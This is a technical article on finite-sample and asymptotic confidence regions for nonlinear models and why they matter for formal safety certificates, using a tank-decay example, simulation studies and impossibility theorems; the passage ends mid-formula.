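# Finite-sample and asymptotic confidence regions for nonlinear parameter estimation, and their use in formal safety verification

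## What does a confidence region promise, and what does a safety verifier need?

A confidence region is a set of parameter values, computed from noisy data, that contains the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. Researchers report one when they fit a model with a few unknown constants, such as the rate at which a drug leaves the blood. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually by computer, to establish that a system meets a requirement. When the constants in the system's model have been estimated, the best-fitting value almost certainly differs from the true one, so the engineer proves the requirement for every value in a confidence region. The guarantee can be no more reliable than the region, and for most regions in everyday use, statisticians have proved the stated probability only in the limit of infinite data.

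### Fitting a nonlinear model

Suppose a contaminant washes out of a tank, and a technician measures its concentration y_i at times x_i. A simple model puts the concentration at time x at f(x, θ) = θ₁ exp(−θ₂x), where θ₁ is the starting concentration and θ₂ the removal rate. The measurements follow

y_i = f(x_i, θ*) + ε_i, for i = 1, …, n,

where the ε_i are random errors and θ* is the true parameter, the value that generated the data. (Most of the theory takes for granted that there is one, though a model can also be wrong at every θ.) The model is nonlinear because θ₂ sits inside an exponential.

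Nonlinear least squares picks the value θ̂ that minimises S(θ) = Σ (y_i − f(x_i, θ))², the sum of squared differences between data and model. For a linear model, setting the gradient of S to zero gives an explicit solution, which Csáji (2017) writes out in *On the Reliability of Regression Models*. A nonlinear model usually has no such formula, so a program has to search for the minimum step by step, and it may stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest one.

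Squaring the differences has a justification when the errors are Gaussian. If they are independent and normal with mean zero and variance σ², the log-likelihood of θ (the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to the observed data) is

−(n/2) log(2πσ²) − S(θ)/(2σ²).

The likelihood depends on θ only through S(θ) and falls as S(θ) grows, so for any σ, the θ that minimises S maximises the likelihood. With Laplace errors, which have heavier tails, the maximum-likelihood estimate instead minimises the sum of absolute differences. An analyst can still minimise S(θ), but the result is no longer the maximum-likelihood estimate.

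### Three kinds of coverage

The true parameter θ* is fixed, but the confidence region C_n, computed from n data points, is random because it depends on the data. Its coverage at θ is P_θ(θ ∈ C_n), the probability that the region contains θ when θ generates the data. Once the data are in, a particular region either contains θ* or does not, and nobody can tell which. A 95% confidence level therefore refers to how often the procedure produces a region that contains θ*, not to any single region.

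Coverage can vary with θ and with n. Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2025), in *Can we have it all?*, set out how the possible guarantees relate. Write δ for the permitted error rate, 5% for a 95% region. A region is asymptotically valid pointwise if, for each fixed θ, its coverage tends to at least 1 − δ as n grows. It is asymptotically valid uniformly if the infimum of the coverage over all admissible θ, meaning the worst case, tends to at least 1 − δ. A finite-sample guarantee drops the limit:

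inf_θ P_θ(θ ∈ C_n) ≥ 1 − δ for every n ≥ 1.

The infimum is needed because the true θ is unknown. A region is exact if its coverage equals 1 − δ at every θ and every n. The finite-sample guarantee implies the uniform limit, and the uniform limit implies the pointwise one, but neither converse holds.

The pointwise limit guarantees no minimum coverage at any finite sample size, as estimating a success probability p shows. After k successes in n trials, the textbook 90% interval is p̂ ± 1.645 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with p̂ = k/n. This is a Wald interval, the one-dimensional case of the Fisher-information ellipsoid. Its coverage tends to 90% for every fixed p strictly between 0 and 1. But if n = 50 and p = 0.02, the probability of no successes is 0.98⁵⁰, about 36%. The interval then shrinks to the single point 0 and misses p, so the coverage is at most 64%. More data help at p = 0.02, but at any n,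 a small enough p makes it nearly certain that every trial fails, so the infimum of the coverage over p is zero.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues computed coverage for this same setting of 50 samples and a 90% level in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024). The Wald interval's coverage fell below 90% for many values of p. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation, had coverage of at least 90% for all values of p.

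They also single out a weaker guarantee that is easy to take for the real one. Many common intervals for p reach the nominal level only on average over p from 0 to 1. A region that covers 99% of the time over nine-tenths of the parameter range and 59% of the time over the remaining tenth averages 95%. If the true parameter of a particular plant lies in the bad tenth, its owner has a 59% region, however good the average. (Bayesian regions have an average guarantee of this type, with the prior as the weights.)

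A region that covers the true parameter at least as often as promised for every parameter value usually covers it more often than promised for some values. Derumigny and colleagues prove that no confidence set for a success probability p is both valid at every n and uniformly exact in the limit. For any fixed n, the data become almost certain to be all failures as p approaches zero, so coverage approaches 100% if the set for that outcome contains p and zero if it does not. Exact regions do exist in special cases, such as Student's interval for the mean of a normal distribution. Validity alone is easy to achieve, since the whole parameter space is a valid region with 100% coverage, so a useful region must also be small. *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference* (2025) similarly criticizes validity as a criterion because extremely conservative sets meet it by definition.

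### Building a region by inverting a test

Many finite-sample regions come from a construction called test inversion. Take one candidate value θ₀ and ask whether the data are compatible with it. A test at level δ consists of an acceptance set A(θ₀), a collection of possible data sets that has probability at least 1 − δ when θ₀ is true. Repeat this for every candidate and keep the ones that the test does not reject:

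C = {θ₀ : the observed data lie in A(θ₀)}.

Then C contains θ* exactly when the data lie in A(θ*), which happens with probability at least 1 − δ.

The infinitely many tests need no correction for multiple testing, because the region excludes θ* only if the test at θ* rejects it. The tests at other values affect the region's size but not its coverage.

Suppose we have a single measurement y = (θ*)² + ε, where ε is standard normal, and we accept θ₀ when |y − θ₀²| ≤ 1.96. If y = 9, the region contains every θ₀ whose square lies between 7.04 and 10.96, which gives two separate intervals, from −3.31 to −2.65 and from 2.65 to 3.31. The coverage is 95% with one data point and no linear approximation, but the region is disconnected, so it is not an ellipsoid. If y = −3, the region is empty and therefore misses θ*, which is one of the 5% of cases in which the method fails.

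The construction also works in reverse, since any confidence region defines a test that rejects the values outside it. *High-dimensional instrumental variables regression and confidence sets* (2011) uses this duality for joint hypothesis tests. In either direction, the resulting guarantee is no stronger than that of the original test or region. *Cohort-Anchored HonestDiD* (2025), an econometric method, tests each candidate value of its target, but its coverage guarantee is asymptotic when the covariance must be estimated from the data. Csáji inverts a rank test whose error rate is exact at every sample size when the noise terms are independent and symmetric about zero, so the resulting region also has exact coverage.

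### What a verifier does with a parameter set

A verifier takes a model, a set of parameter values and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every value in the set. For the tank, the property might be that the concentration is below 0.5 after ten hours, and the set might be the box with θ₁ between 8 and 10 and θ₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The verifier bounds the prediction over the whole box at once, because testing individual values would prove nothing about the values in between. Since θ₁ exp(−10θ₂) rises with θ₁ and falls with θ₂, its largest value is 10 exp(−3), about 0.498, so the property holds throughout the box and the verifier issues a certificate. If the box extended down to θ₂ = 0.29, the maximum would be 0.55, and the verifier would report that it could not prove the property.

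When differential equations describe the system, the program typically encloses the reachable set, which is every state the system can enter from the permitted starting states, inputs and parameter values. It then checks that the enclosure contains no unsafe states. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem et al., 2025) includes this reachability analysis among the methods for checking controllers that rely on learned physical models.

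In AI safety, the question comes up in proposals for quantitative safety guarantees. The scheme known since 2024 as guaranteed safe AI has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects the outside world; a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a £59 million programme along these lines, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme director, explained that frontier models were improving so fast that a dedicated machine-learning team was no longer worth funding. ARIA moved the team's £18 million into mathematical tooling, dropped a planned call for cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity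 the priority. Rolling cybersecurity funding was open in September 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, by the current director, Ammann, gives the end of 2027 as the closing date and treats scientific modelling, for example of epidemics and climate, as a further frontier. Unlike verified software, epidemic models have many constants to estimate, and a proof about such a world model covers only the parameter values that the verifier received.

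### From the region to the certificate

The argument that carries a proof from the region to the real system is short.

1. The region C contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever θ* is.
2. The verifier issues a certificate only when it has proved the property for every θ in C.
3. Suppose the verifier has issued a certificate and the certificate is false, so that the property fails at θ*. Every θ in C has the property, so θ* is not in C.
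4. A false certificate therefore requires the region to miss θ*, and this has probability at most δ.

If the tank's true parameter is (9, 0.28), the concentration after ten hours is about 0.55. The certificate for the box is then false, even though the verifier's computation was correct.

The engineer may choose the property after seeing the region, or prove fifty properties over the same region, and the chance that any certificate is false is still at most δ, because all the certificates are true whenever the region contains the true parameters. The verifier may also use a larger set that encloses C, which is often much easier to handle. δ limits how often an unsafe tank gets a safety certificate. It is not the share of issued certificates that are false, since every safety certificate issued for an unsafe tank is false.

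Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, prove a version of this argument for Markov decision processes, models in which an agent's actions lead to new states with certain probabilities. In their example, a controller communicates with a Mars rover over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability of successful communication is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The weights v₁ and v₂ are known and depend on the position, while θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of the channels. Independent samples of the rover's transitions give an interval [l, u] for each probability, for instance by the Clopper–Pearson method. If there are m probabilities to estimate and each interval misses the true value with probability at most δ/m, then all the intervals are correct together with probability at least 1 − δ. Each interval restricts (θ₁, θ₂) to the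 strip l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u, and the overlap of the strips is the confidence region. The worst performance of a control policy over that region is then a lower bound on its real performance, again with probability at least 1 − δ. The first step of the argument holds at every sample size here because Clopper–Pearson intervals do.

Two papers connect data to formal verification in other ways. *Fast Constraint Extraction for Corrective Control under STL Specifications* (2026) treats a parameter that is itself random, as when products vary from unit to unit. If the parameter lies in a fixed set with probability c and the property holds for every value in that set, a random unit has the property with probability at least c. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) keeps a nominal model and adds just enough uncertainty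 to account for every measured trace, using linear programming to find the smallest reachable sets. Its formal guarantee covers only the measured traces, though its models did better than the baselines in experiments on unseen behaviour. Neither approach gives the probability that a region computed from data contains one fixed, unknown θ*.

With an asymptotic region, the first step of the transfer argument fails, so the bound of δ in the last step no longer holds. A false certificate still requires a miss, but the probability of a miss at the actual sample size is unknown, and the theorem describes only how it behaves as n grows. For example, a rule that returns the empty set up to the millionth data point and an excellent region from then on is asymptotically valid. Until it switches, the verifier can certify any property, since every property holds for every member of the empty set.

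A uniform limit comes closer to what the verifier needs. Derumigny and colleagues show that, for any error rate slightly above δ, there is a sample size N beyond which the region is valid at that rate for every θ. Returning the whole parameter space for samples smaller than N turns it into a finite-sample region. But their proof shows only that N exists, and an engineer with 40 measurements needs to know whether N is 30 or 30,000. Under a pointwise limit there may be no common N, because the sample size needed can depend on the unknown distribution of the data, as it does for one of the theorems in *Simple subvector inference on sharp identified set in affine models* (2019). Statisticians call a region honest when one sample size works for all admissible models. *Honest Confidence Sets in Nonparametric IV Regression and Other Ill-Posed Models* (2016) treats honesty in this sense as necessary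 for practical value, though it is still a property of the limit.

Verification tools make this mistake. Budde and colleagues surveyed programs for statistical model checking, which estimate by random simulation how likely a model is to meet a requirement. Many were unsound, meaning that their intervals miss the true value more often than the stated confidence level allows, often because the intervals were based on the central limit theorem. One popular stopping rule is to simulate until the Wald interval is narrow enough. The final interval's coverage approaches the nominal level as the target width goes to zero, but it can fall short at any width a user would actually set.

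## Why do Fisher-information ellipsoids miss the true parameter too often?

Most fitting programs report uncertainty as an ellipsoid centred on the least-squares estimate or, for a single parameter, as the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. Boggs and Donaldson observed in *The Computation and Use of the Asymptotic Covariance Matrix* (1989) that such regions require little computation, are often adequate and are familiar to practitioners. But at realistic sample sizes their coverage can fall far below the nominal level.

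### From the Jacobian to the ellipsoid

Let X be the Jacobian of the model, the n × p matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of the prediction f(x_i, θ) with respect to θ_j. Close to the true parameter, the vector of predictions is roughly f(θ*) + X(θ − θ*). Putting this into the sum of squares turns the fit into a linear regression, with the solution

θ̂ − θ* ≈ (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε.

The error of the estimate is therefore a weighted sum of the measurement errors. If the measurement errors are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the sum has covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. The sum is normal if the measurement errors are normal. Otherwise, the central limit theorem makes it approximately normal when n is large and no single measurement dominates, a property called asymptotic normality. For normal errors, XᵀX/σ² is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the expected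 log-likelihood curves at its peak, so the covariance of the estimate is the inverse of the Fisher information.

Since σ is usually unknown, programs substitute s² = S(θ̂)/(n − p) for σ². The 95% ellipsoid is then the set of all θ with

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ XᵀX (θ − θ̂) ≤ p s² F,

where F is the 95% quantile of the F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom.

For a linear model with normal errors this region is exact at every sample size. For a nonlinear model it depends on three approximations:

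- The model is close to linear over the whole region.
- The Jacobian at the estimate, which the program can compute, is close to the Jacobian at θ*, which it cannot.
- The weighted sum of the errors is close to normal.

All three improve with more data, because the estimate approaches θ* and the region shrinks to a neighbourhood where the model is nearly linear.

O'Brien and Silcox (2024) show in *Nonlinear Regression Modelling* that the linear approximation replaces the sum-of-squares curve S(θ) with a parabola that has the same minimum. The Wald interval is the range of θ where this parabola stays below a threshold. They fit the curve x/(θ + x) to four simulated points and get θ̂ = 5.87 with a standard error of 1.28. The 95% Wald interval runs from 1.81 to 9.93, while applying the same threshold to S(θ) itself gives 3.00 to 12.71.

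### Four measurements of a decaying concentration

Suppose the tank's starting concentration is now known to be 1 and the only unknown is the removal rate θ per hour. The technician takes four measurements of the concentration after two hours, each given by y = exp(−2θ) + noise. The noise is normal with a known standard deviation of 0.1, so the mean of the four measurements has a standard error of 0.05 and is exactly normal without relying on the central limit theorem.

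Suppose the observed mean is m = 0.05. Then θ̂ = −ln(0.05)/2 ≈ 1.50. The slope of exp(−2θ) at the estimate is −0.1, so the standard error of θ̂ is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, and the 95% ellipsoid is the interval 1.50 ± 0.98, or [0.52, 2.48].

Test inversion instead keeps every θ for which exp(−2θ) lies within 1.96 × 0.05 = 0.098 of the observed mean, that is, between −0.048 and 0.148. Every large θ qualifies because exp(−2θ) is never negative, so the exact interval is [0.96, ∞). The data show that the contaminant washes out fairly fast but put no upper limit on the rate.

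An engineer asks a verifier to prove that θ ≤ 3, perhaps because a faster flow would overload a filter downstream. The verifier issues the certificate if it is given the ellipsoid, but with the exact interval it reports that it cannot prove the bound.

The ellipsoid's certificate is unreliable over repeated data sets too. If θ* = 1.5, the true concentration is 0.0498, and the outcomes divide as follows:

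- With probability 16% the observed mean is zero or negative. Then S(θ) keeps falling as θ grows, and there is no estimate and no ellipsoid.
- With probability 9.3% the observed mean exceeds 0.116, and the upper end of the ellipsoid falls below 1.5.
- In the remaining 75% of cases the ellipsoid contains θ*.

The coverage is thus about 75% if a non-positive mean counts as a miss. The upper end should fall below θ* 2.5% of the time but does so almost four times as often. The lower end never lies above θ*.

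These upper ends are too low because the standard error is computed from the Jacobian at the estimate. For example, a mean of 0.12 is only 1.4 standard errors too high, but it gives θ̂ = 1.06, where the decay curve is much steeper than at 1.5. The computed standard error therefore drops from 0.50 to 0.21, and the upper end is 1.47. The same noise that lowers the estimate also makes it look more precise. If the slope at the true parameter were used instead, the upper end would practically never fall below θ*, though the lower end would sometimes be too high.

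The relative error in the miss rate grows with the confidence level. The upper end of a 99% interval should fall below θ* in 0.5% of data sets but does so in 5.0%, a factor of 10. For a 99.9% interval the figures are 0.05% and 2.3%, a factor of 46. O'Brien and Silcox noticed the same tendency in their four-point example, where the Wald interval was closer to the one based on S(θ) at the 90% level than at 95%. Safety cases tend to use high confidence levels, where the ellipsoid is least accurate.

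The coverage also depends heavily on θ*. It is 95% at θ* = 0.5 and 94% at θ* = 1, but 27% at θ* = 3 and 13% at θ* = 5. For verification, the important error is certifying a tank with θ* above 3. At θ* = 3.5, the ellipsoid lies entirely below 3 in 24% of data sets and so leads to a false certificate. The exact interval leads to one in 4.7% of data sets. In half of these the interval is empty, and a careful engineer would question the model instead of certifying the tank.

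### The same data in other coordinates

Nothing obliges the technician to work with θ. The time constant 1/θ describes the tank just as well, and so does log θ. The same asymptotic theory gives a symmetric interval for each, which can be converted back into a range for θ. With the observed mean of 0.05, the results are:

| Quantity with the symmetric interval | 95% range for θ | Does the range prove θ ≤ 3? |
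|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.52 to 2.48 | yes |
| log θ | 0.78 to 2.88 | yes |
| 1/θ | 0.91 to 4.33 | no |
| exp(−2θ) | 0.96 to ∞ | no |

All four have the same asymptotic guarantee, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one, but whether the verifier issues a certificate depends on which one is used. The last row is the exact interval, because the model is linear in exp(−2θ).

Chen and Jennrich (1995), in *Diagnostics for Linearization Confidence Intervals in Nonlinear Regression*, point out a limit to this arbitrariness. The interval for a fixed quantity, such as the removal rate, changes when the analyst transforms that quantity but not when the analyst reparameterizes the rest of the model.

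A good choice of coordinates can therefore correct an ellipsoid's poor coverage, but finding one is hard. *A Note on Parameter-Effects Curvature* (Cook and Witmer, 1984) reported that the best choice was known only for models with one parameter, and called trial and error time-consuming and often unrewarding. *Analysis of Nonlinear Regression Models* (Peddada and Haseman, 2005) adds that well-behaved parameters are often hard for scientists to interpret. A verifier can use such parameters anyway, because it can work in any coordinates for which someone supplies the conversion.

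### Measuring the curvature

The n measurements can be treated as a single point in n-dimensional space. As θ varies, the model's predictions trace out a p-dimensional surface in that space. Hamilton, Watts and Bates call this surface the solution locus in *Accounting for Intrinsic Nonlinearity*. Least squares picks the point on the surface closest to the data. The ellipsoid is correct if the surface is flat and equal steps in θ produce equal steps along it. In 1980 Bates and Watts proposed a measure of how badly each condition fails.

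Start at θ̂ and move through parameter space at constant speed in some direction h. The predictions move along the surface with velocity v = Xh and an acceleration a, which comes from the second derivatives of the model. Split a into a part a_N perpendicular to the tangent plane and a part a_T within it. Then

intrinsic curvature = max over h of s√p ‖a_N‖ / ‖v‖²,

parameter-effects curvature = max over h of s√p ‖a_T‖ / ‖v‖².

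Intrinsic curvature measures how much the surface bends, and changing the coordinates does not affect it. Parameter-effects curvature measures how unevenly the parameter values are spread over the surface, so it depends on the coordinates. The factor s√p makes both curvatures independent of the units of measurement.

Bates and Watts judged the linear approximation reasonable when both numbers are below 1/√F, with the same F as in the ellipsoid. On the tangent plane, the 95% region is a ball of radius s√(pF), and the rule requires this radius to be smaller than the surface's radius of curvature. Peddada and Haseman use a cutoff half as large.

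In the decay example the intrinsic curvature is zero, because the four predictions are always equal and trace a straight line. The parameter-effects curvature is 0.05/m. At m = 0.05 it equals 1, above the cutoff of 0.51, so the rule correctly flags the ellipsoid [0.52, 2.48] as untrustworthy.

Cook and Witmer tested the rule against exact regions and found errors in both directions. Their first case was a turkey-feed experiment on amino acid supplements, with 35 observations and a three-parameter growth curve. The intrinsic curvature was small, at 0.14, but the parameter-effects curvature was 1.14, about twice the cutoff. The approximate and exact joint regions nearly coincided, although under the rule the ellipsoid should have been poor. The 95% intervals for the rate parameter were −9.58 to −4.67 and −9.68 to −5.06.

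The opposite error occurs in the Fieller-Creasy problem of estimating the ratio of two population means. When the estimated means are 3 for the denominator and 0 for the numerator, each with a standard error of 1, the parameter-effects curvature is 0.33, below the cutoff of 0.41, and the intrinsic curvature is zero. Yet the exact interval for the ratio is 32% longer than the approximate one, and the boundaries of the two joint regions differ by 67% on average along one axis. When the estimated means are about 62 for the denominator and 1,960 for the numerator, the parameter-effects curvature rises to 1.02, but the two intervals for the ratio are nearly identical, at 30.65 to 32.66 and 30.62 to 32.62.

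Cook and Witmer compared the shapes of the regions, not their coverage, and their standard for "close enough" was partly subjective. When they showed a series of plots of the regions to several people, few agreed with the cutoff, and most would have accepted the linear approximation at somewhat higher curvature.

The analyst also has to compute the curvature at the estimate, and this weakness of the rule matters more for safety. In the decay example, a data set passes the curvature check (0.05/m < 0.51) whenever its observed mean m exceeds 0.098. Every data set that puts the upper end of the ellipsoid below θ* = 1.5 has a mean above 0.116, so all of these pass. About 17% of all data sets pass, and the ellipsoid misses θ* in 55% of those. An engineer who used only the ellipsoids that passed would therefore miss θ* more often than one who used them all.

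### Coverage in simulations

Researchers usually measure coverage by picking a true parameter, simulating many data sets, computing the region for each and counting how often it contains the true parameter. The best-known study of this kind for nonlinear least squares is by Donaldson and Schnabel (1987). In their primer, O'Brien and Silcox quote three of its results for nominally 95% Wald intervals, with coverage as low as 75.0%, 44.0% and 10.8%, depending on the data and the model. Likelihood-based regions generally did much better.

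Boggs and Donaldson summarise the same study more mildly, saying that linearised intervals for single parameters appear reasonably good in practice, while joint regions for all the parameters can be very inadequate. Their claim about single parameters is hard to reconcile with an interval that covers the true value 10.8% of the time, unless such cases are rare. Inadequate joint regions are a problem for verification, because a property of a system usually depends on several parameters at once and the verifier then needs the joint region.

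Chen and Jennrich's simulations support the view that single intervals are usually good and occasionally poor. They took 40 parameters from 14 nonlinear models and simulated 1,000 fits for each, with normal errors. For 35 of the parameters, the nominal 95% interval had coverage between 93.5% and 96.6%, close to the target given a simulation error of about one percentage point. For the other five, coverage was between 83.2% and 89.8%. Two of the models have identical results for three of their four parameters and are apparently the same curve with the fourth parameter written differently. The interval for that parameter had 83.2% coverage in one version and 95.7% in the other.

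They also devised an index that predicts the coverage from the second derivative of a standardised estimation error. It worked well, predicting 85.7% for the parameter with 83.2% coverage. But they calculated it from the true parameter, and in practice an analyst has to substitute the estimate. In the decay example with an observed mean of 0.12, the formula then predicts 93% coverage, whereas the coverage at the true θ* = 1.5 is 75%.

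Peddada and Haseman show what kind of experiment produces the bad cases by simulating the Hill model, a standard dose-response curve in toxicology. The response to dose x is b xᵈ/(xᵈ + cᵈ), where b is the maximum response, c is the dose that produces half of it, and d is the steepness. They used five doses from 0 to 125, with 3, 10 or 20 animals at each, standard normal errors and 1,000 simulated data sets per setting.

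When c was 50 and b was 100, the intervals for b and c covered at least 91% of the time, even with three animals per dose. When c was 125, equal to the highest dose, and b was 25, the data included only the lower half of the curve. With three animals per dose and d = 1, coverage was 75% for b and 71% for c. With d = 1.5, coverage for b was 66%. Adding animals improved coverage slowly. At d = 1 with 20 animals per dose, it was still only 89% for b and 86% for c. The interval for the steepness d covered at least 98% of the time in these settings. An alternative formula for the covariance raised the 66% coverage for b only to 75%.

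In most of these settings, the intrinsic curvature was small but the parameter-effects curvature was very large. In one case, its median was 55, against a cutoff of 0.27. The decay example is similar in that the data barely constrain a parameter in one direction, but the ellipsoid is symmetric.

All these simulations used normal errors. Simonoff and Tsai (1986), whose results Peddada and Haseman report, found coverage as low as 75% without outliers and about 15% with them. One-sided coverage can also be less accurate than the two-sided figures suggest. *Comparisons of Approximate Confidence Interval Procedures for Type I Censored Data*, a simulation study of lifetime data, found that one-sided bounds from normal-approximation and likelihood-ratio methods were further from their nominal coverage than two-sided intervals. Safety requirements are often one-sided, like θ ≤ 3, so correct two-sided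 coverage would not be enough.

*The NLIN Procedure*, the documentation for a widely used SAS regression program, warns that bias in the estimates can make the reported standard errors and confidence limits invalid.

### Why some valid regions have to be infinite

No formula can give a finite interval with correct coverage in the decay example. To prove this, let U be the upper end of a valid 95% region, with U = ∞ if the region has no upper bound.

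1. Write P_θ for the distribution of the data when the removal rate is θ, and P_∞ for the distribution when the true concentration is zero. The two differ only in the mean of the measurements, exp(−2θ) against 0. Let d(θ) be the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. It is about 0.38 at θ = 1.5, 0.02 at θ = 3 and 0.0004 at θ = 5, and it tends to zero.
2. A region that contains θ has an upper end of at least θ. Validity therefore requires P_θ(U ≥ θ) ≥ 0.95.
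3. Switching to P_∞ changes this probability by at most d(θ), so P_∞(U ≥ θ) ≥ 0.95 − d(θ).
4. Let θ grow. The left side tends to P_∞(U = ∞) and the right side to 0.95. So if the true concentration is zero, the region is infinite with probability at least 95%.
5. Switching back gives P_θ(U = ∞) ≥ 0.95 − d(θ) for every θ.

At θ* = 1.5, any valid region computed from these four measurements must be infinite at least 57% of the time. The exact interval is infinite 83% of the time. If a method always returns a finite region, P_∞(U ≥ θ) tends to zero as θ grows, and so does the method's coverage at θ. Its worst-case coverage is therefore zero, whatever its nominal level.

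More measurements help at any fixed θ. With 400 measurements instead of four and the same observed mean, the exact interval is [1.41, 1.61] and the ellipsoid is [1.40, 1.60]. But the proof holds for any number of measurements, because a large enough θ always makes the concentration indistinguishable from zero. The ellipsoid's asymptotic guarantee is therefore pointwise: it holds at each fixed θ, but not uniformly over all θ.

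Gleser and Hwang (1987) proved the general result in *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*. They studied errors-in-variables models, in which the x_i are also measured with error, and related problems such as inverse regression, which infers x from an observed y. For key parameters of these models, they showed that no confidence interval can have both positive worst-case coverage and finite expected length. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, stress that this holds for any fixed sample size, however large. One way to avoid this is to let the data determine when to stop sampling.

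Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, extended the result to a much wider class of models. Suppose that some set of parameter points all give the data the same distribution, and that arbitrarily close to this set the quantity of interest takes every value in an unbounded range. Suppose also that the distribution of the data varies continuously with the parameters. Then, under mild technical conditions:

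- At the points in that set, a valid region with level 1 − α is unbounded with probability at least 1 − α, and nearby it is still unbounded with high probability.
- If the same data sets are possible under all parameter values, a valid region is unbounded with positive probability everywhere, even far from the trouble.
- A region that is always bounded has a true confidence level of zero.

The last point covers the Wald ellipsoid. It also covers corrected standard errors and bootstrap versions, as long as they produce bounded regions.

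The original tank model θ₁ exp(−θ₂x) meets these conditions. If the starting concentration θ₁ is zero, the removal rate θ₂ has no effect on the data, and every value of θ₂ can occur with θ₁ arbitrarily close to zero. Assuming θ₁ ≠ 0 does not help, because values near zero are enough to cause the problem. The ratio of two means has the same problem when the denominator is near zero. Its exact confidence region is a bounded interval only if the estimated denominator differs significantly from zero. Otherwise the region is the whole line or the line with a gap.

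*Impossible Inference in Econometrics* places these theorems in a common framework, in which near-unidentifiability is enough to rule out bounded regions.

According to *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016), that condition is weaker than the one under which no test can distinguish any alternative from the null hypothesis.

A bounded region therefore gives no warning when the data contain almost no information about the parameter. Moreira and Schlemper (2026), in *Confidence Sets under Weak Identification*, illustrate this with an estimate of how strongly consumption growth in the United States responds to interest rates. The Wald interval is −0.09 to 0.20. Inverting one test that stays valid when the parameter is barely identified gives the whole real line. Inverting another gives −0.27 to 0.12, which is possible because validity requires unbounded regions only some of the time. Software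 that tests values on a finite grid, a common practice, can hide unbounded regions. When Moreira and Schlemper checked 158 published specifications, this practice misreported whether the region was bounded in more than 40% of them.

If an exact method returns an infinite region, that region has to count as an answer, and the verifier has to be allowed to fail on it. Tsao (1998) proved that discarding infinite regions can reduce worst-case coverage to zero. In the decay example with θ* = 1.5, the exact interval is finite in 17% of data sets and contains θ* in only 85% of those. At θ* = 5, it contains θ* in about 0.2% of the data sets where it is finite.

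### What a physical bound changes

An infinite region can still yield a certificate. For example, the interval [0.96, ∞) is enough to prove that the concentration after ten hours is below 0.5, since faster removal only lowers it. An infinite region is a problem when the property fails at large θ or the verifier accepts only bounded sets.

A bound on θ from outside the data can then help. If the pump cannot remove contaminant at a rate above 5 per hour, the engineer can cut the exact interval down to [0.96, 5]. Coverage is unchanged because θ* satisfies the bound, so the shortened interval contains θ* whenever the original did. The verifier now has a bounded interval and can prove any property that holds up to θ = 5. It still cannot prove θ ≤ 3, because the bound adds no information about where θ lies between 0.96 and 5. Similarly, Dufour's theorem for bounded ranges shows that where the data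 cannot identify the parameter, a valid 95% region must be as wide as the whole permitted range at least 90% of the time.

Knowing that θ is at most 5 does not improve the ellipsoid's coverage, which is still 75% at θ* = 1.5 and 27% at θ* = 3, because removing impossible values cannot add back a true value that the region has already missed. A limit chosen for convenience can also exclude θ*. Fitting programs often ask for a search range, and users often enter a round number. If θ* lies outside that range, a region confined to it always misses θ*.

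## Are likelihood-ratio regions reliable when data are few?

The usual alternative to the ellipsoid is the likelihood-ratio region, the set of all parameter values that fit the data almost as well as the best fit. It makes no linear approximation to the model, so it can be lopsided, disconnected or infinite. But the standard cutoff for "almost as well" comes from a large-sample theorem.

### Wilks' theorem and the threshold

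Write ℓ(θ) for the log-likelihood and θ̂ for the value that maximises it. The likelihood-ratio statistic of a candidate θ is

Λ(θ) = 2[ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ)],

and the region contains every θ with Λ(θ) ≤ c. For normal errors with known variance σ², the statistic is (S(θ) − S(θ̂))/σ², the scaled increase in the sum of squares.

In 1938 Samuel Wilks proved that Λ(θ*) tends to a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom as the sample grows, where p is the number of parameters. For a 95% region, c is therefore 3.84 with one parameter, 5.99 with two and 18.3 with ten. When the errors are normal and the surface of predictions is flat, S(θ*) − S(θ̂) is the squared length of the error vector's projection onto a p-dimensional plane, which is σ² times a chi-square variable. With enough data, the region covers a patch of the surface small enough to be nearly flat, so the chi-square result holds approximately.

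The theorem requires θ* to lie inside the parameter space, not on its boundary. Gallant (1982), in *Nonlinear Statistical Models*, lists further conditions for the large-sample theory of nonlinear least squares. The model must have continuous first and second derivatives. As the number of observations n tends to infinity, θ* must be the only parameter value that minimises the limiting average squared distance between the model's predictions and the true ones. The matrix XᵀX/n, where X is the Jacobian at θ*, must also tend to an invertible matrix.

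Models with abrupt switches violate the smoothness condition. In *Threshold Regression with a Nearly Integrated Threshold Variable* (2026), the regression equation changes when a variable crosses an unknown level. The likelihood-ratio statistic for that level has a different limiting distribution, with a nominal 95% critical value of 7.35. For some non-normal errors, even this value gives coverage of at most about 90%, no matter how much data there are.

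If σ is unknown, the statistic becomes n ln(S(θ)/S(θ̂)), and the chi-square threshold is too low even for a linear model. For the mean of four normal measurements, the nominal 95% interval has 88% coverage. The usual remedy is the F-based version,

S(θ) ≤ S(θ̂)[1 + pF/(n − p)],

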